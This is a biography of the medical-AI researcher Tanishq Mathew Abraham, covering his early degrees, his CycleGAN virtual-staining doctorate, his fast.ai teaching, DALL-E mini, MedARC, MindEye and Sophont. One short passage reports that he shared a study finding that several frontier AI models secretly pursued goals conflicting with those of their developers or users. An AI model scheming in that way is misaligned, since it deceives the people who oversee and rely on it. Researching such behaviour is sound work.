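# Tanishq Mathew Abraham: a professional biography, from early university study to Sophont

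## Early university study and doctoral research at UC Davis

Tanishq Mathew Abraham is an American researcher in medical AI. He is the chief executive of Sophont, which he and Paul Scotti founded in February 2025 to build AI models for medicine. He trained as a biomedical engineer at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis), where he finished his doctorate at 19.

A few terms recur throughout Abraham's career. Most of his AI research concerns neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the output is close to what the developer wants. A generative model produces new data, such as an image or a paragraph, that resembles its training data. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many specific tasks. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the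 weights so that anyone can run or adapt it. A multimodal model works with several kinds of data at once, such as images, text and lab results. Abraham's doctoral research used generative models that were small by today's standards.

### Education

Abraham began taking classes at American River College, a community college in Sacramento, at 7. In his doctoral dissertation, *Virtual staining of slide-free microscopy images with deep learning*, Abraham (2023) recalls that he could not be on campus alone, so his mother took two classes with him. He was home-schooled from the age of 7 and received his high school diploma at 10, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Ten Year Old Has Already Graduated From High School in California*. In 2015, at 11, he left American River with three associate degrees, which are two-year community college qualifications. NextShark's *Indian-American Graduates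 as a Biomedical Engineer at 14* lists the subjects as mathematical and physical sciences, general science, and foreign language studies.

According to UC Davis, Abraham arrived as a transfer student in fall 2016, when he was 13, earned his bachelor's degree in June 2018, and began his doctoral studies that fall. He defended his thesis on 12 May 2023, aged 19, and announced it the same day in a post that American Kahani's *Meet Tanishq Mathew Abraham, One of the Youngest to Receive a Doctorate* (2023) reprints. The university conferred the degree on 15 June, when he was 20 and already running MedARC, an open online research community for medical AI.

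Press reports give different ages for the same events, mostly because Abraham's birthday falls in June, just before the graduation ceremonies. He was 14 for nearly all of his last undergraduate term and, according to NextShark, turned 15 a few days before the ceremony. His age at graduation is therefore 14 in his own *About Tanishq* and 15 in UC Davis' *Teenage Engineer* (2018). His graduation cap read "Started at 12, finished at 14". He was 12 when UC Davis accepted him, as Diya TV reported in May 2016, but 13 when classes began.

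The "youngest" claims come from the press. CBS News' *14-Year-Old Will Be Youngest Engineering Student To Graduate From UC Davis* makes one in its title. The American Bazaar's *Son of Indian American parents explores AI's potential* calls him one of the youngest PhD holders in the world, and CBS News' *19-year-old graduates with PhD from UC Davis* says he "may be the youngest ever PhD graduate". The worldwide claim deserves the most doubt. Neither CBS News report names anyone for comparison, and the university's own 2023 notice gives his age without calling him the youngest.

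### A heart-rate monitor that does not touch the patient

Biomedical engineering students at UC Davis spend almost a year on a team design project, starting from a medical need and ending with a prototype. Abraham's team proposed its own need, measuring burn patients' heart rates without contact, which had interested him since he was nine. Ordinary monitors use a sensor placed on the skin, which is unsuitable when the skin is burned.

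Abraham compared the idea to the tricorder, the handheld medical scanner in *Star Trek*. He lists his teammates on his website as Connor Dougherty, Michelle Mao, Ben Price and Sagar Shah. They used input from clinicians to shape the design and built what he called, in an interview with UC Davis, "a really simplified prototype". He did not explain in that interview how the device picked up a pulse or how accurate it was, so it is better regarded as a student project than as a working medical device. ABC7's *15-year-old graduates with honors from UC Davis with engineering degree* (2018) describes a device for measuring the heart rate of a "bird", presumably a mishearing of "burn".

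The California Aggie's *Age is just a number* describes Abraham's two years as an undergraduate in a biomedical engineering lab, where he worked on artificial cells, tiny sacs that can make proteins somewhat as real cells do. This work led to a review article in the journal *Physical Biology*, with Abraham as first author. He later switched to deep learning, and credits an online course from fast.ai with making the switch possible.

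### From glass slides to ultraviolet light

For his doctorate, Abraham joined the laboratory of Richard Levenson, a pathologist at UC Davis. Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue, and Sophont later developed its own model for the field. Abraham was Levenson's first graduate student, and Levenson had not done a PhD himself. In his dissertation, Abraham calls the experience "a learning process for both of us".

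They worked on a problem that starts with how long a laboratory takes to make a slide. A technician first soaks the sample in formalin to preserve its structure, then removes the water with alcohol and other solvents. The technician embeds the tissue in paraffin wax so that it is firm enough to cut into slices 4 to 6 thousandths of a millimetre thick, then mounts a slice on glass, rehydrates it and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purplish blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Pathologists call this combination of dyes H&E. The process takes hours and often days, which is too slow for a surgeon who needs to know during the operation whether any tumour remains at the edge of the cut. Surgeons instead rely on frozen sections, which take roughly 20 to 60 minutes, require considerable skill and often contain artefacts.

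Levenson's laboratory had already developed a way to image tissue without preparing a slide. *Microscopy with ultraviolet surface excitation for rapid slide-free histology* (Fereidouni, Harmany and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, called MUSE. Ultraviolet light at about 280 nanometres penetrates only a few thousandths of a millimetre into tissue, roughly the thickness of a normal slice. Dyes on the surface absorb the light and glow in visible colours, while everything deeper stays dark, so the tissue doesn't need to be thinly sliced. The user cuts a flat face, stains it for as little as 10 seconds, rinses it for 20 and photographs it with an ordinary colour camera. The sample can still be used for later tests.

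In a first trial, diagnoses from MUSE images essentially matched those from H&E slides in 39 of 42 cases. The result was encouraging, but the trial was small. Fereidouni and colleagues pointed out that US regulators had cleared digital slide scanning only after a process covering more than 2,000 specimens. Levenson, who co-founded a company to sell the technology, also had a stake in the outcome. Evidence has accumulated slowly since. *Neuropathological Applications of Microscopy with Ultraviolet Surface Excitation (MUSE)* reports relatively high diagnostic accuracy on 27 brain tumour biopsies.

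MUSE images show the same anatomy as H&E slides but in different colours: nuclei glow against a dark background, whereas an H&E slide has dark nuclei on a light one. They also show the relief of the tissue surface, and the dyes distinguish some tissues that look alike on a slide. This extra information might one day be useful, but pathologists who have spent their careers reading pink and blue slides have to learn to read the new images.

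The proposed fix is virtual staining, in which software redraws the image to look like the familiar dyed slide. Levenson's group already had a colour-mapping tool that did this by formula, but the user had to specify the expected colours, and it could handle only nuclei and cytoplasm. Other groups had trained neural networks on matched pairs of images, made by photographing a thin slice before and after staining. This method doesn't work with MUSE, because once a technician has processed and sliced the block, the cells on the slide are no longer exactly those in the MUSE image.

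### How a CycleGAN learns without pairs

Abraham, Shaw and colleagues (2020) used CycleGAN, a method that needs only two separate sets of images, in *Slide-free MUSE Microscopy to H&E Histology Modality Conversion*. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) had introduced CycleGAN in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, where they used it to turn horses into zebras and photographs into Monet-style paintings.

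It builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks compete. A generator makes images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improvement in one forces the other to improve. This is not enough for translation, because the generator could turn every MUSE image into a convincing H&E image of some other piece of tissue, and the discriminator would not detect the mismatch.

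Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second generator to run the other way, with a discriminator of its own, and required the round trip to end where it began. Their comparison is with a sentence translated from English into French and back. Call the MUSE-to-H&E generator *G* and the H&E-to-MUSE generator *F*. For MUSE images *x* and H&E images *y*, the cycle-consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

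The double bars mean the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images, and 𝔼 means the average over the training images. Training minimises this quantity, multiplied by 10, together with the two GAN losses.

A toy MUSE image might have four grey pixels with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The bright first pixel is a nucleus. If *G* correctly makes the nucleus dark and the surroundings light, it might produce (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7), which *F* might translate back into (0.8, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3). These values differ from the original by 0.1, 0, 0.05 and 0. The differences sum to 0.15, which is multiplied by 10 to add a penalty of 1.5 to the total. Training then adjusts both generators to reduce this penalty. If *G* had produced the same realistic slide for every input, *F* could not have recovered the original and the penalty would have been far larger.

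Suppose *G* changes only the tint and keeps the brightness. The nucleus becomes a white gap, and the dark surroundings become nuclei. The image makes no medical sense, but *F* can reverse the change exactly, so the cycle loss is zero. The discriminator may also classify the image as real, because real H&E slides contain both white gaps and dark nuclei.

Abraham and colleagues ran into this failure when they trained on raw MUSE images: the model turned bright nuclei into white space and dark regions into nuclei. To fix this, they first inverted the colours and intensities. Inverting the toy image gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7), where the nucleus is already dark, so the lazy translation is close to the right one.

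### Judging the results

The training set contained only 344 H&E tiles from one slide of a human kidney with cancer and 136 MUSE tiles from one image of similar tissue. Abraham and colleagues compared CycleGAN with two related methods, DualGAN and GANILLA, and with the older colour-mapping tool. Translating the tiles of a large image separately left visible seams, so the team translated overlapping tiles and blended them, giving most weight to pixels near each tile's centre.

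They had no matched slides for comparison, so for each method they trained a new network, called a "critic", to distinguish the method's output from real H&E images. The table gives the percentage of generated images that the critic identified as generated after a given number of passes through its training data. A lower percentage indicates more realistic output, and random guessing would identify about half.

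| Passes | CycleGAN | GANILLA | DualGAN | Colour mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| 5 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 94.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 67.7 | 81.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 71.9 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 |

CycleGAN performed best, though the critic still identified nearly three quarters of its images as generated. The bigger weakness of this evaluation is that the critic measures only whether an image looks like H&E, not whether the nuclei are in the right places. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that human inspection was still the best measure.

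Later chapters of the dissertation include evaluation by human readers. One project, with researchers at Georgia Tech and Emory University, was published as *Label- and slide-free tissue histology using 3D epi-mode quantitative phase imaging* (Abraham, Casteleiro Costa and colleagues, 2023). It applied CycleGAN to images from a microscope that needs no dye and can look below the tissue surface. Inversion was necessary there too. Five neuropathologists showed no significant difference in how they interpreted the virtual and real H&E images of brain tissue, though a result from five readers does not establish that the two are equivalent.

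A second check used a classifier trained on real H&E images of rat brain to distinguish tumour from healthy tissue. It scored 95.2% on the virtual images. All its mistakes were healthy tissue classified as tumour, mainly because the CycleGAN had added dark, tumour-like nuclei around blood vessels where there were none.

Researchers call such inventions hallucinations, and the danger was known before Abraham began. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGANs to convert one type of brain MRI scan into another. Half of the input scans contained tumours. They varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0 to 100% and ran a classifier on the translated scans. As that share rose, the classifier found more tumours in the output, including in scans of healthy brains. A GAN learns to match the overall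 mix of its target images, so if none of them contain tumours, removing tumours from the output helps it do so. The cycle loss does not reliably prevent this, because the generator can hide the information needed to reconstruct the original scan in the translated image.

Cohen and colleagues skewed their data on purpose and called the result a caricature, so their experiment establishes the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in practice. Still, they advised doctors not to interpret such images directly without tools to verify the translation. Abraham agreed that a CycleGAN trained on biased data can "cause" or "cure" cancer in an image, but argued that careful preparation makes disastrous errors less likely. His own preparation included matching the size of nuclei across the two sets of images, discarding out-of-focus regions and choosing new training images in response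 to earlier mistakes. He also thought some minor hallucinations acceptable or even desirable, for instance when the network cleans up an imaging artefact.

His results support the first half of that argument. The second half is harder to accept for diagnosis, because a network that removes blemishes may also remove something that matters, and the pathologist could not tell from the finished image.

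Abraham's list of remaining work included better evaluation and new ways to collect matched images. Two years later, *Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training* (2025) still described virtual staining as lacking evaluation methods made for medicine. *Virtual 3D H&E Staining from Phase-contrast Back-illumination Interference Tomography* (Durr, 2026) introduced a dataset that addresses part of this gap by matching three-dimensional images of unprocessed tissue, point by point, with fluorescent labels on the nuclei. Researchers can use it to check the nuclei in a virtual stain against the real ones.

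## Kaggle, fast.ai and public writing on AI research

During his doctorate, Abraham built a reputation outside the university by entering machine learning competitions, helping develop open-source software, teaching part of a free online course and posting about new research on social media.

### Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given problem, such as diagnosing a disease from sensor readings. The organiser usually publishes labelled examples for training and unlabelled examples for the test. Entrants submit predictions for the unlabelled examples, and Kaggle scores them against hidden answers. Abraham says he won two silver medals and two bronze. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, silver means roughly the top 5% and bronze the top 10%, so this is a good record but well short of the site's best.

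Abraham rose higher in Kaggle's other rankings. The site ranks users separately for competitions, datasets, notebooks and discussion. A notebook is a document that combines working code with text and charts. Its author earns a gold medal through the votes of experienced users, according to Nothing Labs, another Kaggle user's site. A user's ranks can differ widely. When Analytics Vidhya's *Kaggle Grandmaster Series* profiled Rohan Rao in 2021, he ranked 100th in competitions but 6th in datasets and 12th in notebooks.

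When Abraham wrote a short biography at 19, in the fifth year of his PhD, he was a Kaggle Master in both notebooks and discussion. His Bluesky profile gives the higher rank of Notebooks Grandmaster. Nothing Labs counted only 84 people worldwide with that title. The title reflects how useful other users found his code and explanations, not how accurate his models were.

Abraham also writes that several papers, including one in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used a dataset he released on Kaggle. He names neither the dataset nor the paper, so his own account is the only source for this claim.

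### fast.ai

Jeremy Howard was Kaggle's first president and chief scientist. He later started Enlitic, an early company applying deep learning to medicine, and co-founded fast.ai, a self-funded research lab. The lab runs a free course, *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*, for people who can program but have no background in AI research, and maintains fastai, a free software library for training neural networks.

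Abraham learned deep learning from the fast.ai course and became a regular on its forum under the name ilovescience. He describes himself as one of the forum's top five members. The American Bazaar lists him as a contributor to the fastai library and an instructor on the course.

He did his main teaching in the second part of the course. In September 2022 Howard announced *From Deep Learning Foundations to Stable Diffusion*, in which students would build an image generator from scratch. Stable Diffusion, released a few weeks earlier, produces pictures from written descriptions. The University of Queensland hosted the live class, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was a partner. Howard had dominated earlier courses, but a student's notes, *Practical Deep Learning For Coders 2022, Lesson 9* (2022), describe this one as shaped by former students, including Abraham.

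Abraham and Wasim Lorgat, another fast.ai contributor, taught the lesson on the mathematics of diffusion, assuming only high-school mathematics and the earlier lessons. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In the standard version, training starts with a clean image *x*₀ and mixes in random noise *ε*:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number *ᾱₜ* sets how much noise is mixed into the image, from almost pure noise near 0 to an almost clean image near 1. The network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

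If a pixel has value 0.8, *ᾱₜ* is 0.64 and the sampled noise is −0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the squared error is 0.01. Solving for the clean pixel with the predicted noise gives (0.34 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.725, close to the true 0.8. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation, and a numerical encoding of the written description guides each step.

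The course went on to newer research. In one paper that the students implemented, the network predicts mostly the clean image when there is a lot of noise and mostly the noise when there is little, which keeps the task from becoming trivial at either extreme. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who previewed some of the lectures, recalled that they covered papers released only days before.

In April 2023, Howard released more than 30 hours of course video and thanked Abraham and Jonathan Whitaker for helping present several lessons. In the same announcement, Abraham called the course one of a kind, though he had helped make it and worked for Stability AI. By then, Howard had also joined Abraham in launching MedARC.

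### DALL-E mini

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that turned written descriptions into images, but did not release it. That July, a team of eight that included Abraham built a small open imitation during a community event run by Google Cloud and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The team's report, *DALL·E mini*, explains how the model works.

The model treats an image as a kind of text. A network called a VQGAN, trained partly with a discriminator like the ones in Abraham's doctoral research, divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid and replaces each square with one of 16,384 codes. A language model called BART learns to predict the resulting sequence of 256 codes from the caption, one code at a time. Given a new caption, BART generates a sequence of codes, which the VQGAN turns into a picture. Quality varied, so the team generated 128 pictures for each caption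 and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text, to choose the best eight.

DALL-E mini had about 0.4 billion weights, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion, and trained on 15 million captioned images instead of 250 million. Training took three days on a single machine, which would have cost less than $200 to rent, and experiments would have added about $1,000. The team achieved this largely by reusing networks that others had trained. The pictures were much worse than OpenAI's. Faces came out badly, many images had watermarks, and pictures of doctors and engineers mostly showed white men.

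The project's credits show that Abraham took part but not what he did. He is listed fifth of eight authors in the team's preferred citation, Dayma, Patil and colleagues' *DALL·E Mini* (2021). The project's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, lists the same eight people as its initial developers without specifying their individual contributions.

The model went viral in June 2022, after upgrades improved its pictures. It was soon producing around 50,000 images a day under the new name Craiyon. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* credits the first author, Boris Dayma, with building it. Abraham can fairly claim a share in the original project, but the credits do not show whether he worked on the upgrades that made it famous.

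### Sharing papers on X

Abraham posts on X, formerly Twitter, as @iScienceLuvr. He had more than 28,000 followers there by the 2022–23 academic year, including the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jeff Dean. In late 2024 he was also sharing papers on Bluesky, although he complained that its post length limits made this harder. He later told Bluesky readers that Twitter would probably always have his updates first.

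A typical post gives the paper's title, a link and its main finding, often in the paper's own words. When Abraham shared *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, he explained that the method trains a language model to reason backwards from an answer as well as forwards from a question, and quoted an average improvement of 13.53%. In December 2024 he summarised *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* in two lines. The paper's model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word.

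Abraham seldom evaluates the papers he shares, and when he does, he is brief. In January 2025 he called *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, which is about the type of model he had used in his doctorate, "a very interesting paper". His followers get a fast selection of new work, but they have to judge for themselves whether the results are sound.

In a December 2024 post, Abraham asked how anyone could solve a problem in Advent of Code, an annual programming contest, in nine seconds. He later reported that others had found what looked like an automated pipeline using a small OpenAI model, and linked to an archived copy of the deleted code.

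That month he also shared *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a study of whether AI models will secretly pursue goals that conflict with those of their developers or users. His post consisted of the title, a link and a sentence from the paper naming five models that had done so. Since he shares many papers without comment, the post is not evidence of his view. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on catastrophic risks from AI.

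### The DeepSeek post

Abraham gave more of his own opinion on his blog, which he restarted in early 2025 with *Debunking DeepSeek Delusions*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. Its reported training cost was so low that investors began to doubt whether AI companies would keep buying as many chips, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply. Abraham wrote that the post addressed five myths he had seen spreading online. An article by Tencent Technology relays his reasoning about how much the training had cost and whether DeepSeek had invented anything.

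The commonly cited cost, about $5.5 million, came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it trained further to make R1. Abraham pointed out that this figure excluded the further training, which he thought might have added only a few hundred thousand dollars. He otherwise found it credible because several outside estimates, based on chip prices and the sizes of the model and its training data, were close to it. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them at each step, which makes it far cheaper to train than its size suggests.

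He stressed that DeepSeek's reported training cost covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments or salaries. He thought it unfair to criticize DeepSeek for these omissions, since other companies usually leave salaries out of their training costs too.

Other analyses support this reading. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* traces the figure to 2.788 million hours of chip use at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and notes that DeepSeek's paper excluded the cost of earlier research. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, called the $6 million headline wrong and put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware well above $500 million. The figures are compatible because the first is the rent for a single training run and the second is the price of machines DeepSeek could use for many. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the additional training for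 R1 had cost about $294,000, in line with Abraham's guess.

Abraham highlighted three techniques when discussing DeepSeek's originality, including its version of attention and a scheduling method called DualPipe. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to earlier ones, and DeepSeek's version saves memory by storing a compressed record of those earlier words. DualPipe schedules work across many chips so that they spend less time waiting for one another.

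The third technique, called GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek used rewards that a computer can verify, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network: the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward *rᵢ* is compared with the average for the group:

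$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answer more likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

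Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a major part of AI training during 2025. DeepSeek also repeated its success with its V4 models in 2026, which Willison described on their release as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

People still argue over whether DeepSeek copied its rivals. *'DeepSeek' directory*, an online reading list, lists a 2026 report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of harvesting more than 16 million conversations through over 24,000 fake accounts. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek drew on a competitor's work as well as its own. The three techniques would still be just as original, and DeepSeek published them for anyone to use.

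This openness appealed to Abraham. When he announced Sophont on Bluesky a few weeks later, he wrote: "We need a DeepSeek for medical AI".

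## MedARC and Stability AI

Abraham worked towards open medical AI for two years before announcing Sophont. In February 2023, while he was a doctoral student and a part-time employee of Stability AI, he launched the Medical AI Research Center (MedARC) with Jeremy Howard. They wanted to build foundation models for clinical use and to do the research in public, where anyone could join in.

### How MedARC works

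Abraham founded MedARC and was its chief executive. At the launch, Howard argued that open-source research and foundation models were two of the biggest gaps in medical AI, and that MedARC would fill both. A year later Howard was an adviser, according to Stability AI's *Celebrating One Year of MedARC*. The American Bazaar reported that Stability AI was the main partner and supplied computing, money and expertise. MedARC also partnered with a medical imaging centre at Stanford University.

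Two of its first projects were already under way. One used brain scans to reconstruct what people see and had started at LAION, an open community known for its image datasets. The other generated chest X-rays and had produced a paper in November 2022.

MedARC operates mainly through a public Discord chat server. Anyone with a project idea can fill in a proposal template and email it to Abraham. A shorter template covers projects that need less than three months and fewer than 50 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. Clinicians can bring a medical problem and a dataset, and MedARC provides computing and helps them assemble a team. Machine learning researchers without a project can introduce themselves on the server and ask for one. MedARC releases models and data where privacy and the law allow.

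The code for MindEye, the brain-scan project, was public throughout, and the team posted recordings of its weekly video calls. Volunteers who contributed became co-authors, and an appendix to the paper lists what each of them did, including experiments that did not make it into the final model. The organisers of a later MedARC project, *Reminder*, promised in its notes to credit anyone who made a meaningful contribution. MindEye still depended on institutions, since a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton led it and Stability AI provided the computing.

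### Research director at Stability AI

Abraham joined Stability AI full time as a research director in August 2023, three months after defending his thesis, and continued to lead MedARC. Paul Scotti, who had led MindEye from Princeton, joined him in November to lead brain imaging research. Griffin Adams, who had recently finished a PhD at Columbia University, joined in January 2024 to lead work on clinical language models.

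In March 2024, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned after quarrels with investors and a series of senior departures. Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* that the company had explored selling itself while investors pressed its managers about its finances.

The date Abraham left Stability AI is not publicly known. In April 2024 the company was still promoting MedARC's research in its *MindEye2* paper. A paper revised that December lists Stability AI as his affiliation, but papers often keep an author's affiliation from when the work was done. He and Scotti incorporated Sophont in February 2025.

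### MindEye: from brain scan to picture

In MedARC's best-known project from this period, researchers tried to use brain scans to work out what a person was looking at. For *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye*, Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

The team used existing data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from people who spent up to 40 hours each in a scanner looking at photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph appeared for three seconds on three separate occasions. MindEye uses readings from 13,000 to 16,000 voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, in the region at the back of the brain that responded most strongly to the pictures. The team trained a separate model for each of the four people who had completed every session. It trained each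 model on about 25,000 scans and tested it on 982 photographs that were not used in training.

MindEye relies on CLIP, the model that Abraham's team had used to rank pictures in DALL-E mini. CLIP converts an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. MindEye's main network, which has 940 million weights, learns to predict the photograph's embedding from the voxels alone. MindEye can then use this prediction to pick the right photograph from a set of candidates, a task called retrieval.

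For retrieval, training pulls each prediction towards the embedding of the right photograph and pushes it away from the others. Call the prediction from scan *i* *pᵢ* and the embedding of its photograph *tᵢ*, both scaled to length 1. In its basic form, the loss for one scan in a batch of *N* is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(p_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(p_i\cdot t_m/\tau)}$$

The product *pᵢ · tₘ* measures how similar the prediction is to photograph *m*, and *τ* sets how heavily small differences count. Suppose a batch has three photographs, *τ* is 0.2, and the similarities are 0.8 for the right photograph and 0.6 and 0.2 for the others. The fraction is about 0.71 and the loss 0.35. If training raises the right similarity to 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.23. MindEye applies the same calculation in the other direction, from photographs to scans. Early in training,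 it also blends pairs of scans to create extra examples.

To generate new pictures, the team also trained a small diffusion model, called a diffusion prior, that turns the main network's output into a realistic CLIP embedding. The loss above trains the main network to make predictions that are closer to the right photograph than to the wrong ones, but this does not make them realistic embeddings. Without the prior, an image generator would produce poor results from them. The prior works like the diffusion models that Abraham taught at fast.ai, except that it removes noise from embeddings instead of images.

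A ready-made image generator then produces the picture. It starts from a blurry sketch of rough colours and positions, which a separate network predicts from the same scan. MindEye makes 16 pictures and keeps the one that best matches the retrieval prediction, without using the original photograph.

Given a scan and 300 candidate photographs, MindEye picked the right one more than 90% of the time. It did equally well at picking the right scan for a given photograph. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time, and earlier methods had scored below 50%. The task requires fine detail, because the test set includes more than a dozen pictures of zebras.

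The gains in reconstruction were smaller. In a standard test, a reconstruction passes if it is more similar to its original photograph than a reconstruction of another photograph is. With similarity measured by CLIP, MindEye's reconstructions passed 94.1% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the best earlier method. Guessing would score 50%, so this test is much easier than retrieval, and a reconstruction can pass with many details wrong.

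These scores also come from favourable conditions. During testing, the team averaged the three scans of each photograph to reduce noise. With a single scan, one of the two retrieval scores fell to 77.6%. With training data from only two sessions with one participant, both fell below 20%. A model trained on one person could not be used on another, and MindEye had only been shown to work on everyday scenes. People can easily defeat it by moving their heads or thinking about something else. Scotti and colleagues concluded that the technique was not yet practical outside research.

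Abraham is last of the MindEye paper's 12 authors and shares the role of senior author with Kenneth Norman of Princeton. According to the paper, he oversaw the project, ran early experiments with a VQGAN, the kind of network used in DALL-E mini, and kept the work on track through contact with MedARC and Stability AI. Scotti devised the project, led the team, and worked with Atmadeep Banerjee to develop the models and draft the paper. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the paper a spotlight presentation in 2023.

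At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and copyright in July 2023, Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks (2023), argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* that training on copyrighted material was fair use. His written testimony includes a picture of MedARC's fMRI research, with a caption suggesting that disturbances in perception could help doctors diagnose neurological conditions. MedARC's timeline lists this as a Senate hearing that discussed its work, but the written testimony mentions the work only in that caption and a footnote, neither of which names Abraham.

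### MindEye2: one hour in the scanner

Few patients could spend 40 hours in a scanner. In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) set out to reduce the scanning time to one hour by reusing what a model had learned from other people's scans.

The difficulty is that every brain has a different shape and organisation, so a voxel in one person has no exact counterpart in another. MindEye2 gives each person a separate first layer, which converts that person's voxels into a list of 4,096 numbers. Everyone shares the rest of the network. For person *s* with voxel readings *xₛ*, the first step is essentially

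$$z=W_s x_s$$

where *Wₛ* is a table of weights learned for that person alone. The team kept this step simple so that it would be less likely to fit the noise in a small amount of data.

The team first trained MindEye2 on data from seven people at once. It then added a first layer for an eighth person and continued training on that person's first session of 750 image viewings. Researchers can show a new person any photographs, whereas many earlier methods for aligning brains required everyone to look at the same ones. The team also switched to a richer version of CLIP and adapted a newer Stable Diffusion model to generate images from its embeddings.

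The table shows average scores for the four people who completed all the sessions. MindEye's results differ from the originals because the team recalculated them on a fuller release of the dataset.

| Model | Hours of data from the person | Finding the photograph from a scan | Finding the scan from a photograph | Reconstruction test, judged by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye | 40 | 84.1% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
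| MindEye2 | 40 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| MindEye2 | 1 | 57.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

With all 40 hours of data, MindEye2 is close to perfect at retrieval but no better than MindEye on this reconstruction test. With one hour, it does far better than chance but much worse than either model does with 40 hours. Scotti and colleagues describe the one-hour results as similar in quality to those of earlier single-person models that used the full data. This description fits the weakest method they compared, which scored 82.1% on the same reconstruction test, but not MindEye.

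After one hour of data, MindEye2 found the right photograph 78% of the time for one participant and 38% for another. The one-hour models may have had a slight advantage because the team scaled the scans using statistics from all of a person's sessions. In a check on one participant, training first on a single other person worked about as well as training first on seven, so the benefit of training on other people does not seem to depend on a large group.

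MindEye2's initial pictures often looked distorted, so the team passed them through a second image generator to make them more realistic. Human raters judged the refined version closer to the original photograph about 72% of the time. Yet the unrefined version did better on several automatic tests, and it matched the scans slightly better according to a separate model that predicts brain activity from images. Refinement may therefore make a picture more convincing but slightly less faithful to the recorded brain activity. Abraham had faced a similar problem with hallucinations in virtual staining.

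Early versions of the paper swapped the labels of the two retrieval scores because of an error in the code. Shakib Hosseinzadeh, who is not one of the authors, reported it, and the team corrected the paper and published the fix. The error did not affect the accuracy of the reconstructions.

Abraham is again listed last, this time among 11 authors. Scotti led the project and worked on every part of it, while Abraham and Norman oversaw it and helped frame and revise the paper. MedARC has since developed a version that reconstructs pictures within seconds of a scan.

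### Chest X-rays with Stanford

Abraham had a smaller part in two projects led by Stanford researchers. *RoentGen* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2022) adapted Stable Diffusion to produce chest X-rays from written descriptions. Hospitals hold many X-rays, but experts have carefully labelled few of them for training AI, and synthetic images might help make up for the shortage.

The team trained Stable Diffusion further on X-rays from a Boston hospital, using the summaries in the radiologists' reports as captions. This training adjusted both the network that removes noise and the one that interprets text. For example, a user could then ask for a large collection of fluid on the right side of the chest, and the model would draw it on the left of the image, following radiologists' convention.

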